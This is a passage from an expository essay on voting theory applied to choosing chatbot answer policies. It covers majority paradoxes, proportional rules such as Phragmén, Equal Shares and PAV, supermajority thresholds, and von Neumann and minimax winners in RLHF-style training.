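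Even with a high average majority, the majority policy can lose to other rivals. Suppose the model also has to answer 97 prompts on which all five people agree. The average majority rises to (97 × 100% + 3 × 60%)/100 = 98.8%, but a rival that differs from the majority policy only at the three disputed prompts still wins 3 to 2. Chatbots are probably often in this position, since people agree about most everyday requests and disagree about a few contested ones. Baharav and colleagues show that if the majority is at least three quarters at every prompt, no rival can beat the majority policy. The proof uses the same count, restricted to the prompts where the rival differs.

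According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), Anscombe's paradox also cannot occur if every two people disagree on less than about 41.4% of the issues. The example does not meet this condition, because people with different favourites disagree on two prompts out of three.

Another safe case arises when the prompts can be ordered so that each person changes their answer at most once from one end to the other. For example, people might want blunt answers about mild symptoms and gentle answers about serious ones, and disagree only about where to draw the line. Baharav and colleagues prove that no rival can then beat the majority policy if everyone weights the prompts the same way.

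### When people care how answers fit together

So far, each person has judged the answer to each prompt separately. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018) gives the example of a voter who supports a higher property tax only if a proposal to improve the roads also passes. People may likewise want a chatbot's answers to be consistent across prompts. Suppose there are two prompts, a request for a joke about a left-wing politician and a request for a joke about a right-wing one. Five people rank the possible policies as follows.

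| Number of people | First | Second | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | joke about both | joke about neither | joke about only one |
| 2 | joke about neither | joke about both | joke about only one |
| 1 | joke about the left only | joke about both | neither, then the right only |

If each person votes at each prompt for the answer in their favourite policy, the joke about the left-wing politician passes by 3 to 2 and the joke about the right-wing politician fails by 3 to 2. The chatbot then jokes only about the left-wing politician, which is what one partisan wanted, but the other four people would prefer it to joke about both politicians or neither. Joking about both is the Condorcet winner, since it beats "neither" by 3 to 2, "left only" by 4 to 1 and "right only" by 5 to 0. The theorem doesn't apply because the first four people's preferences aren't separable.

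Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, give an example with an even worse result. A town votes separately on a swimming pool and a tennis court and ends up with both, the worst outcome for four of its five voters. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that separate votes can even produce the combination everyone likes least.

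People may also want balance. Brams and colleagues discuss American voters who split their votes between the parties so that neither controls the whole government. Similarly, someone might accept a chatbot that takes a side on some contested questions as long as it doesn't always take the same side.

A rater who compares two answers to one prompt cannot express a preference for consistency across prompts. A whole-policy vote based on expected return cannot register it either if the rewards are for single prompt-response pairs, because the return is then a sum over prompts. "Joke about both" and "joke about neither" together contain each possible answer once, as do "left only" and "right only", so the two pairs have the same total return. The two consistent policies therefore cannot both give a person a higher return than the two inconsistent ones. To record a preference for consistency, developers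 would need to ask people about sets of answers and use a reward that depends on the whole set.

It's unclear how often this matters. Lang and Xia consider separability very demanding, partly because few of the possible rankings satisfy it. With two yes-or-no issues, 8 of the 24 possible rankings are separable, because any of the four outcomes can be the favourite, its opposite must come last, and the middle two can go in either order. With three issues, only 384 of 40,320 are, or about 1%. But these shares don't measure how common separable preferences are, since real opinions aren't random. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) claims that voters' preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues. For a chatbot, separability seems a reasonable assumption when one prompt is about recipes and another is about medical symptoms, but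 a poor one when the prompts are about two politicians.

The Los Angeles ballots included three propositions on borrowing for environmental projects. About 26% of voters supported all three and 25% opposed all three, but the winning combination was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6% had chosen. That looks like the joke example, but the ballots don't prove that anyone wanted consistency, because someone who likes environmental spending would vote for all three even if they judged each one separately.

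One possible remedy is to hold the elections in sequence and announce each result before the next vote. In the joke example, the joke about the left-wing politician passes first, and four people then vote for the other joke to match it. Lang and Xia show that this is safest when there is an order in which each person's preference at every step depends only on earlier results. Such an order would be difficult to find for a chatbot's prompts. The first four people in the joke example violate the condition, because what they want at the first prompt depends on what happens at the second.

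### The case for separate elections

Although BBB beats AAA, AAA seems the better policy if all prompts matter equally to everyone. Switching from AAA to BBB gives three people one more wanted answer each but takes three away from each of the other two, so the total number of wanted answers falls from 9 to 6.

When people's preferences are separable, separate elections always maximise total agreement across people and prompts, because the sum is highest when each prompt gets the answer that most people want. Brams and colleagues prove this for combinations of three offices and note that the total resembles a Borda count, in which a ballot gives a combination more points the more offices the two agree on. The argument gives every agreement equal weight, so it fails when the stakes are unequal.

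Separate elections are also simple and transparent, because people answer one question per prompt instead of comparing complete policies, and anyone can check each result by counting votes. A whole-policy vote gives more power to whoever chooses which policies go on the ballot. By offering only AAA and BBB, that person could get B adopted at every prompt, even though a majority prefers A at each one.

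Voting prompt by prompt also makes honest voting easier. If preferences are separable and each prompt has two possible answers, nobody can gain by voting for the answer they like less. With three or more alternatives, as in a vote over all eight policies, no voting method can guarantee honest ballots under natural assumptions. This is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues in RLHF's favour that, if raters make no mistakes and the training prompts are distributed like those in actual use, RLHF on pooled ratings converges to a prompt-by-prompt rule under which nobody gains by misreporting. That rule is based on the share of raters who choose each answer, so it isn't quite the majority vote used here.

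*The Price of Majority Support* (2022) suggests a compromise between the two approaches, which is to start from the majority policy and change as few answers as possible until most people agree with the result on most issues. AAB meets this standard in the five-person example because it gives persons 1, 2, 4 and 5 two of the three answers they want. Total agreement falls only from 9 to 8, but person 3 gets nothing, and three of the five people would still prefer AAA. Baharav and colleagues report that, when all issues count equally and at least one has a clear majority, some policy always beats its own opposite while agreeing with the majority policy on more than half the issues.

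## What is gained by deciding many prompts together?

Deciding many prompts together lets people concede on prompts they care little about in exchange for getting their way on those they care a lot about. It can also give a minority some of the decisions instead of letting the majority win every time.

### Giving way on what matters less

Suppose two people, like the nurse and the cook earlier, disagree about the answers to two equally common prompts. The first prompt accounts for 0.9 of what person 1 could gain and the second for 0.1. For person 2, these shares are reversed.

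| Policy | Person 1's return | Person 2's return |
|---|---|---|
| coin flip at both prompts | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 |
| each person decides the prompt they care about | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The vote on each prompt is a tie, so separate elections end in two coin flips. The resulting policy is Pareto inefficient, which means that some other policy would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody. Both people would vote to replace it, whereas in the previous section's five-voter example, two people still preferred the policy that separate elections produced.

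The same problem can arise without coin flips. Take the three people from the previous section whose favourite policies were ABB, BAB and BBA. B wins at every prompt by 2 to 1, and BBB is a good compromise if all prompts matter equally. But suppose each person gives a weight of 0.8 to the one prompt where they want A and 0.1 to each of the others. BBB then gives everyone 0.2, while AAA gives everyone 0.8. At each prompt, two people who barely care outvote one who cares a lot. In a whole-policy vote, all three would choose AAA over BBB.

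### How a budget limits exaggeration

Separate elections could ask people how strongly they feel about each prompt, but anyone who wants to win would claim to feel very strongly about every prompt. Limiting these claims makes them more believable. Suppose each person in the two-person example may mark one prompt as important. If they mark different prompts, each person decides the one they marked, and if they mark the same prompt, coin flips decide both prompts. Person 1's returns are then as follows.

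| | Person 2 marks the second prompt | Person 2 marks the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 honestly marks the first prompt | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Person 1 dishonestly marks the second prompt | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Honesty is worth 0.4 more whatever person 2 does.

The scheme works less well for someone who cares strongly about both prompts or about neither, because they have no way to report it. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that this problem shrinks as the number of decisions grows. In its mechanism, each person must report each kind of preference as often as it occurs in the underlying distribution, and the paper argues that people then do best by being as truthful as this rule allows. If the group links many independent copies of the same decision, the loss from keeping people honest becomes negligible.

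Deciding more prompts together reduces the share of preferences people have to misreport. Suppose a person has an even chance of caring strongly about each prompt and must report caring strongly about exactly half. With two prompts, they have to misreport a quarter of their preferences on average. With 100 prompts the figure falls to about 4%, and with 10,000 to 0.4%, because the true share of strong preferences gets closer to a half. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original paper, but the share of misreports still approaches zero as the number of prompts grows.

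According to Jackson and Sonnenschein, the mechanism needs no comparisons between people's utilities, and coalitions cannot manipulate it. But it assumes independent copies of one problem, which is harder to accept for a chatbot that gets prompts about both recipes and symptoms. A nurse may care strongly about more prompts than a cook does, and a budget based on the average user would force the nurse to understate some of her preferences.

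*Linking Decisions and Storable Votes* (Costa, 2010) presents the mechanism alongside a simpler scheme, the economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes. Each voter gets one vote per decision and may save it for later. In the two-person example, person 2 saves the first vote, so person 1 wins the first prompt unopposed. Person 2 then wins the second prompt by 2 votes to 1, and both people get 0.9. However, voters have to guess which future prompts will matter to them.

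Rescaling each person's return once over whole policies, so that it runs from 0 to 1, also acts as a budget, because claiming a higher stake in one prompt leaves less for the others. But it doesn't guarantee honesty, since someone who is sure to win a prompt can pretend not to care about it and claim higher stakes elsewhere.

### A permanent minority

AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) describes five friends who choose an activity every week. Three of them always approve of going to the cinema, so if the majority decides each week, the other two never get anything they want.

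A majority vote over whole policies wouldn't help. If those three like the cinema best, they will also prefer a whole year of films to any other programme. Deciding the weeks together only makes room for a fairer rule, and if everyone cares equally about every week, that rule has a cost. Films every week satisfy 60% of the group on average. If the minority chooses two weeks in five, average satisfaction is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The case for sharing therefore rests on fairness unless the minority cares more about some weeks than the majority does. (Drawing lots each week would give the same average shares, but lots cannot take such differences into account.)

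*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) considers what fairness might require for each individual. It starts with the proportional share, which is 1/n of what a person would get by deciding every issue alone, where n is the number of people. For example, if one of two people values getting their way on four issues at 8, 4, 2 and 1, their proportional share is 7.5. No rule can always give everyone this share, because if two people disagree about a single issue, one of them may get nothing. The paper therefore proposes weaker standards.

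| Standard | What the person should get | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| proportional share | 1/n of the total | 15/2 = 7.5 |
| round robin share | what they would get by taking turns to decide issues, going last and gaining nothing from the others' choices | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| pessimistic share | their favourite answers on 1/n of the issues, namely those they care about least | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Another standard, proportionality up to one issue, requires that each person could reach their proportional share if allowed to change the outcome of one issue.

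Taking turns satisfies all the weaker standards but can be Pareto inefficient. Maximising Nash welfare, the product of people's returns, is Pareto efficient and proportional up to one issue, but it guarantees only 1/n of the round robin share. The leximin rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. It is Pareto efficient and guarantees the full round robin share, but achieves only half of proportionality up to one issue. Computing either the maximum Nash welfare outcome or the leximin outcome is NP-hard.

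Conitzer, Freeman and Shah note that their standards are most interesting when there are at least as many issues as people. For a chatbot with a million users, promising each user one millionth of the total means little, so a useful guarantee has to apply to groups.

### Guarantees for groups

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies a series of rounds in which voters approve one or more alternatives and a rule chooses one. For a chatbot, each round would be a prompt. A group agrees in a round if all its members approve some common alternative. If a group makes up a share α of the voters and agrees in a share β of the T rounds, it deserves α × β × T decisions, rounded down. This applies to every set of voters, so nobody has to define the groups in advance.

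There are two ways to check whether a group got what it deserves:

- **Proportional justified representation (PJR)** requires that enough decisions have the approval of at least one member of the group, who can be a different person each time.
- **Extended justified representation (EJR)** requires that at least one member personally approves enough decisions.

Both axioms also have a weak version, which only protects groups that agree in every round.

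An example with four voters and eight rounds shows the difference between PJR and EJR. Voters 1 and 2 both approve alternative *a* in every round. Voter 1 also approves *b*, and voter 2 also approves *c*. Together, these two voters are half the electorate, so they deserve four decisions. Choosing *b* twice, *c* twice and alternatives that only voters 3 and 4 approve in the other four rounds satisfies PJR, but voters 1 and 2 then approve only two decisions each. EJR rules this out, but choosing *a* four times would satisfy it.

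### How the rules share out decisions

In 1894, Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed a method for electing members of the Swedish parliament, and sequential Phragmén adapts it to a series of decisions. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among people who approve it. The load that an alternative would create is the sum of its supporters' current loads plus 1, divided by the number of supporters, leaving out anyone whose load is already above the result. The rule picks the alternative with the lowest figure, so people who have won little so far get priority.

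Suppose three people always want A and two always want B.

| Round | Load per supporter if A wins | Load per supporter if B wins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | A |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | B |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | tie, say A |
| 5 | 4/3 | 1 | B |

After five rounds everyone has a load of 1, and the pattern starts again. A gets three decisions in five and B gets two.

Chandak and colleagues prove that sequential Phragmén always satisfies PJR. Suppose 40 of 100 people agree in all 10 rounds, so they deserve four decisions, but any of them approve of only three. Their loads then add up to at most 3, so at any point the rule could have given them another decision at a load of no more than 4/40 = 0.1 each. It would therefore never have pushed anyone else above 0.1 to choose something the group didn't want. The other seven rounds added a total load of 7, but the other 60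 people could carry at most 60 × 0.1 = 6 from those rounds, which is a contradiction.

The Method of Equal Shares gives each of n voters a budget of 1 and charges n/T for each of T decisions. Supporters of an alternative split its cost as equally as their remaining budgets allow, and the rule picks the alternative with the smallest maximum payment per supporter. In the example above, with five people and five rounds, each decision costs 1. Supporters of A would pay 1/3 each and supporters of B 1/2 each, so A wins the first three rounds. A's supporters have then spent their whole budgets, so B wins the last two.

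Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) scores all the rounds together. Each voter adds 1 point for the first decision they approve, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, and the rule chooses the set of decisions with the highest total. If three voters approve A and two approve B, choosing A in three rounds and B in two scores 3 × (1 + ½ + ⅓) + 2 × (1 + ½) = 8.5. Switching one round from B to A lowers the total to 8.25, and switching one from A to B lowers it to 8.17.

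| Rule | What it needs to know | Strongest guarantee | Always Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | votes up to the current round | PJR | no |
| Method of Equal Shares | votes up to the current round, and the number of rounds | weak EJR | no |
| PAV | all votes in advance | EJR | yes |

Equal Shares can under-represent a group whose members agree only in the early rounds. Chandak and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and 10 rounds. In the first seven rounds, 70 voters want one alternative and 30 want another, and the 70 win every time. In the last three rounds, the 30 still have their whole budget, but each wants something different and no one has enough budget to decide a round alone. They win no rounds, although PJR would entitle them to two.

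No proportional rule in this setting can make honesty the best strategy for everyone. Under sequential Phragmén, for example, a voter who expects a popular alternative to win anyway can hide their approval to avoid the load and have more influence later.

The core is a stricter standard than EJR. For committee elections, it requires that no group can use its proportional share of the seats to propose candidates whom all its members prefer to the chosen committee. (The proportional veto core is a separate idea, based on what groups can block.) In December 2025, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues still called it a major open problem, in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, whether such a committee always exists when voters approve or disapprove of each candidate. A September 2026 preprint, *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* by Becker, Greger and Peters, proves that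 it does and gives a polynomial-time algorithm to find one. The result applies to committees, which fill their seats from one list of candidates, and doesn't cover prompts, which each have their own alternatives and need exactly one answer.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Chandak and colleagues tested these rules on data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which group of people a self-driving car should harm when it cannot avoid harming someone. Each visitor had made only about 13 choices, too few to model one person accurately, so the researchers trained one preference model for each of 197 countries and treated each country as a voter. For comparison, they trained a single combined model on 100 choices from each country.

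They then simulated 100 decisions with 100 alternatives each, drawn from the 500 alternatives on which the country models disagreed most. Each country model approved its top alternative, and the voting rules combined the approvals. The combined model chose its own top alternative.

In the preprint, the combined model made the same choice as a separate plurality vote in 84% of rounds. It agreed less often with the proportional rules, which spread satisfaction much more equally across countries. Equal amounts of data from every country did not produce a proportional compromise.

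The experiment has limits. Each voter was a model of a country, so small countries counted as much as large ones, and the satisfaction scores came from the same models instead of from people. Chandak and colleagues also chose the alternatives to produce disagreement. When they sampled alternatives at random, the country models mostly agreed, so there were few competing preferences to balance.

They also applied the rules to real ballots from US elections. In Shasta County, California, districts had 32 contests on average. When the most popular option won each contest, voters supported 60% of the outcomes on average. PAV lowered that average only slightly, to 58%, and raised the share for the voter at the 25th percentile from 25% to 34%.

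*Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) proposes the same approach for training the preference models used in RLHF and for mixing the outputs of several generative models.

### Can one fixed policy be proportional?

Under sequential Phragmén or Equal Shares, the answer to a prompt depends on which prompts came before it, so two users who ask the same question may get different answers. PAV can produce a fixed set of answers, but only for prompts listed in advance, and a language model needs a policy that also covers new prompts.

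Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study fixed rules that score each option by multiplying its features by a set of weights and adding up the results. If 60% of people want blunt answers and 40% want the exact opposite, the ordinary average of their preferred weights still favours bluntness, so the majority wins every comparison. The researchers instead treat each person's weights as a direction and propose the angular mean, which is the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to people's own directions, weighted by group size. They prove that, in the long run, it agrees with each group on at least a fraction of comparisons equal to that group's share of the population, if the features are distributed symmetrically in every direction.

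In the example, the angular mean lies 72° from the majority's direction and 108° from the minority's. Agreement falls linearly from 100% at 0° to zero at 180°, so the majority gets 60% and the minority 40%. But the weight on bluntness is only cos 72° = 0.31, while a feature neither group cares about, such as length, gets a weight of 0.95. Length therefore mostly determines whether the blunt answer wins, much as a weighted coin would. The result is proportional, but neither group gets its way on the prompts that matter most to it.

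On the Moral Machine data and two other datasets, people's weights were similar enough that all the rules Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues tested were easily proportional. The angular mean had a clear advantage over the ordinary average only after the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement.

*Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) examines which guarantees are still possible when some combinations of decisions are unavailable, as they are for a real language model.

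### What should people be allowed to trade?

All these methods assume that a gain at one prompt can make up for a loss at another. The axioms of Chandak and colleagues count every round equally, so a 40% minority could get its way on 40 of 100 prompts, all about recipes, and lose every prompt about its own religion. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some issues may be more critical to certain minorities and suggest letting voters report how much each issue matters, but that brings back the incentive to exaggerate. Whoever writes the list of prompts can also make a one-sided policy look proportional by adding many easy concessions.

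Trading votes across prompts can also violate the rights of people who gain nothing from the trade. Suppose a group gives way on a hundred prompts about style and uses its saved votes to make the chatbot reveal private people's home addresses. Better style doesn't compensate those people. Developers could exclude such prompts from the vote, but people disagree about what counts as a right, so somebody still has to decide what to protect. Separate majority votes don't protect rights either, though, and a vote budget at least lets a minority concentrate its votes on what it most needs to defend.

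Proportionality is hardest to defend on questions of fact. Suppose 10% of people believe that vaccines cause autism. If developers applied a proportional rule only to prompts about vaccines, about one in ten answers would have to be false. If they applied it to a broader set of prompts, the group would have a weaker claim to those false answers, because decisions it approves on other topics would also count towards its share. For example, if the group agrees with everyone else about recipes, the decisions on recipes may already give it its full share.

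Even when the truth is uncertain, letting each person decide an equal share of the factual prompts wastes information. If each of 101 people is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but a rule that follows each person equally often is right only 60% of the time. Majorities can still be badly wrong when people's errors have a common source, so it seems better to settle factual prompts by evidence than by any kind of vote.

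## Does majority rule pick a winner among infinitely many policies?

Majority rule usually does not pick a winner. When policies can randomise, often every policy loses a majority vote to some other policy. A rule that requires a larger majority can avoid this, but with many prompts it may need almost everyone to agree. Choosing a policy by lot gives a different kind of winner, and whether it wins depends on whether people vote before or after the draw.

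### Three people and one prompt

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with A, B or C, and each of three people values a different response at 1 and the other two at 0. A policy is a list of three probabilities, such as (½, ½, 0) for a coin flip between A and B. Each person's expected return is the probability that the model gives their favourite response.

If the model always had to give the same response, no policy would lose. In a vote between A and B, for example, persons 1 and 2 disagree and person 3 doesn't care, so A and B tie. But if policies can randomise, every policy loses to some other policy. If we take any response that a policy sometimes gives and split its probability equally between the other two, two people gain and one loses, so the new policy wins 2 to 1.

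In this way, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) loses to (½, ½, 0). That policy loses to (¾, 0, ¼), which persons 1 and 3 prefer. But (¾, 0, ¼) loses to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which persons 2 and 3 prefer.

A series of such votes can even make everyone worse off. Add a response D that is worth nothing to anybody.

| | A | B | C | D | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| After the first vote | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | persons 1 and 2 |
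| After the second vote | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | persons 1 and 3 |
| After the third vote | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 | persons 2 and 3 |

Each change passes by 2 to 1, but everyone's expected return falls from 1/3 to 0.02.

### When a compromise survives

Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, studied majority votes in which lotteries compete with guaranteed outcomes. This is the same as voting over random policies at one prompt. He showed that no lottery can beat every guaranteed outcome and every other lottery. For instance, if a majority prefers football to ballet, football beats any lottery between the two, because anyone who prefers football to ballet also prefers football to a chance of either.

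In his example, a club of 101 members must choose one form of entertainment. Fifty members love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musicals. The football and ballet fans both like the musical only slightly better than the other group's favourite. The musical beats both football and ballet by 51 to 50, so without lotteries it is the Condorcet winner. But a coin flip between football and ballet beats the musical by 100 to 1. If the musical lover prefers football to ballet, football then beats the coin flip by 51 to 50, which completes a cycle.

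The musical would survive if the other members liked it more. Suppose there is one fan of each kind, and the football and ballet fans score their favourite at 100 and their least favourite at 0. If the football fan gives the musical 70, she prefers a lottery only if it has more than a 70% chance of football. If the ballet fan gives it 40, he needs more than a 40% chance of ballet. No lottery can offer both. In general, the musical survives if their two scores for it add up to more than 100. A balanced answer to a contested prompt can therefore win even against random policies, if people on both sides like it enough.

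*Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* gives further examples of majority votes that become cyclical when people can propose mixtures. It also considers choosing the mixture with the highest product of utilities, which would be (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in the three-person example.

### Majority rule in several dimensions

With more prompts or states, a policy is a point in the occupancy polytope. Suppose it lies in the interior, so every action in every state has a positive frequency. Suppose also that the number of people is odd and that nobody is indifferent between all policies. Then the policy always loses to another one:

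1. Choose a small change to the occupancy measure that leaves nobody indifferent.
2. Since returns are linear, everyone who gains from this change would lose from the opposite change, and vice versa.
3. A majority therefore prefers one of the two changes, and an interior policy has room for both.

This is a simple case of a theorem that the political economist Charles Plott published in 1967. Plott considered voters with smooth preferences over points in several dimensions, where each voter has a gradient, the direction in which their utility rises fastest. If the number of voters is odd and an interior point is ideal for one of them, that point is unbeaten under majority rule only if the other voters form pairs whose gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

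*Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended this to a continuous distribution of voters. For any cone of directions, the share of voters whose gradients lie in it must equal the share whose gradients lie in the opposite cone. For a chatbot, the share of people who want slightly blunter medical answers and slightly longer recipes would have to equal the share who want the reverse of both, and the same would have to hold for every other combination of changes.

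With linear returns, a person's gradient is the same at every policy, so nobody's ideal policy is in the interior. If everyone's gradients pair off in exactly opposite directions, all policies tie. Otherwise, every interior policy loses a majority vote to some other policy.

A policy on the boundary can still win, because it can't be changed in every direction. For example, if more than half the people share a favourite policy, it beats all others regardless of the number of dimensions.

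In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) assumed that each voter has an ideal point and prefers alternatives closer to it. He showed that in two or more dimensions, if every point loses a majority vote to some other point, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, so the cycles can cover the whole space. This theorem doesn't apply directly to policies, because people with linear returns have no ideal point in the interior of the polytope, and the polytope limits how far a vote can move the outcome.

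A later version of the result, in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979), requires only that utilities are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Linear returns are continuous, but the second condition fails if two people have the same rewards up to scale, which is likely among a chatbot's many users. When both conditions hold, virtually all alternatives generally belong to one cycle. Someone who controls the order of the votes can then usually reach almost any of them, including ones that are worse for everybody.

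The word "virtually" is needed because votes can't always reach every policy in a polytope. In the three-person example without D, votes can lead from any policy to any other except the three that each give only one response. "Always A" can't win a vote because only person 1 would ever support it.

These results show what can happen if someone chooses the proposals and people vote on each one without thinking ahead. They don't show that real votes would move the outcome this far.

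### How large a majority is enough?

One remedy is to replace a policy only if a larger majority prefers the new one. *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) shows how large this majority must be to guarantee that there is an alternative no other can replace. If the alternatives form a closed, bounded and convex set of dimension d, a change must require the votes of more than d/(d + 1) of all voters. Voters' preferences must also be continuous and convex, where convex means that if someone likes two policies at least as much as a third, they also like any mixture of the two at least as much. The occupancy polytope and linear returns meet these conditions.

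With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| frequencies, and the flow equations fix one frequency per state. If the system can reach every state, the polytope therefore has dimension d = |S|(|A| − 1). The boiler has two states and two actions, so d is 2, which matches its triangular polytope.

| Setting | Dimension | Required majority must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| boiler | 2 | 66.7% |
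| 20 prompts with 2 responses each | 20 | 95.2% |
| 1,000 prompts with 10 responses each | 9,000 | 99.99% |

In the last case, a change would need at least 999,889 votes from a million voters, so 112 opponents could block it. With 9,001 voters or fewer, the rule would require unanimity and would hardly narrow down the choice, because every Pareto-efficient policy survives a unanimity rule.

For a single prompt, a smaller majority than Greenberg's formula requires does not guarantee a winner, even with linear returns. Suppose there are d + 1 people and d + 1 responses, and each person values a different response and no others. Any policy then loses by d to 1 to a policy that takes the probability of one response and shares it among all the others. With several prompts, a smaller majority may be enough when returns are linear, because the formula also has to cover people whose favourite policy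 is in the interior of the policy space.

For a finite list of T alternatives, Greenberg's threshold is (T − 1)/T. For the roughly one million deterministic policies in the 20-prompt case, this is about 99.9999%, much higher than the 95.2% for the polytope. The finite theorem allows people to rank the policies in any order, whereas linear returns rule out most rankings.

### The 64 per cent rule

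In 1988, the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found a voting threshold that stays below 64% in any number of dimensions. They assumed that people prefer alternatives closer to their ideal points and that the density of these points is concave over a convex region. The density can have one peak, for example, but not two with a dip between them. Under these assumptions, no rival can win 64% or more of the vote against the average of the ideal points. As the number of dimensions grows, the threshold approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

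A similar argument works for linear returns. Describe each person by their list of rewards r, and let x be the occupancy measure with the highest return under the average list. The people who prefer a rival y are those for whom r · (y − x) is positive, so their lists all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The average list isn't on that side, since x is the best policy for it. If the distribution of lists is log-concave, as a bell curve is, a side that leaves out the average contains at most 63.2% of people. (This follows from a generalisation of Grünbaum's inequality, which also matters for fairness guarantees.)

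Under this assumption, no 64% majority prefers another policy to the one with the highest total reward. The units of reward still matter, because rescaling some people's rewards can change the average and the shape of the distribution.

The assumption fails if people form separate camps. If each person in the three-response example stands for a third of the population, every policy loses to another by a two-thirds majority, which is more than 64%. So the 64% rule is least reliable on polarising questions, where developers would most want a stable result.

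### Choosing whole policies by lot

At a single prompt, a maximal lottery avoids cycles by winning at least half its comparisons on average. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) extends this idea to a list of policies. In its setting, a system such as a search engine sees a context, tries two actions and learns which one the user prefers. It compares policies using the averaged comparison, with contexts in place of prompts. A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over policies that has at least a 50% chance of beating any policy on the list in this comparison.

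Averaged comparisons can produce cycles even if everybody agrees. Suppose a developer can deploy one of three models, three kinds of prompt are equally common, and all users rank the models' answers as follows.

| Prompt | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| recipe | best | second | worst |
| symptom | worst | best | second |
| travel | second | worst | best |

X gives better answers than Y on two of the three kinds of prompt, Y gives better answers than Z on two, and Z gives better answers than X on two. The von Neumann winner chooses each model with probability one third. If all the users cared mainly about symptoms, they would all choose Y in a whole-policy vote. The problem wouldn't arise with an unrestricted policy class, because a single model could give the best answer to all three kinds of prompt.

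Dudík and colleagues prove that every finite list of policies has a von Neumann winner, a random strategy that at least breaks even against every rival. It exists by von Neumann's minmax theorem because the comparison is a symmetric game, as in Nash learning. Adding identical copies of a policy to the list doesn't affect the guarantee, although it can change the Borda winner.

The list may be very large, so Dudík and colleagues also give algorithms that find an approximate winner without comparing every pair of policies. The number of comparisons they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. However, the algorithms assume access to a procedure that finds the policy on the list with the lowest total loss when given the loss of each action in a series of contexts.

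### Minimax winners over trajectories

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to tasks with many steps in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calling it the "minimax winner". Raters compare two trajectories (complete runs), and the value of one policy against another is the average result over random runs of each. The policy class can be infinite, but it must be convex and compact (for a polytope, closed and bounded). The average result is linear in the probabilities of each policy's runs, so Sion's minimax theorem, which covers infinite sets, guarantees a winner.

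Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization, works as follows:

1. Sample several runs from the current policy.
2. Compare them, and give each run a reward equal to its share of wins.
3. Use these rewards for a step of reinforcement learning, then repeat.

Because the game is symmetric, two learners that started from the same policy would get the same feedback and make the same changes, so the method needs only one. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies during training approaches a minimax winner.

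They first tested the algorithm on three simulated groups whose combined preferences over three options formed a cycle. It found the minimax winner almost exactly, whereas training with a reward model typically converged on a single option. They also gave a simulated four-legged robot cyclical preferences about where to finish. Any position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the centre were better. During training, the robot's finishing position kept moving in a circle.

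The average of the algorithm's policies therefore covered all directions, as the minimax winner should, but the policy at any moment favoured one direction. This matters because the proof applies to the average, while the practical version of the algorithm returns a single policy from training.

On control tasks with a true reward, the algorithm matched or outperformed the reward model. When Swamy and colleagues randomly reversed some of the comparisons, the algorithm did about as well on some tasks but noticeably worse on others. It was better at a task that required earning as much reward as possible early in the run and keeping it below a limit in the last quarter. All these preferences were simulated, the learner could request comparisons whenever it needed them, and none of the experiments involved prompts or language models.

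Later work extends the approach to settings with prompts. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* presents a method for learning a von Neumann winner with a KL penalty from sampled prompts and noisy comparisons of responses. The policy class is unrestricted, so the winner is again a separate lottery for each prompt.

### Drawing one policy or deploying the average

A developer could draw one policy at random and deploy it, or deploy a single policy that mixes the responses of all the candidate policies in the same proportions. With one step per prompt, both options give the same result in averaged comparisons, because each response has the same overall probability under both.

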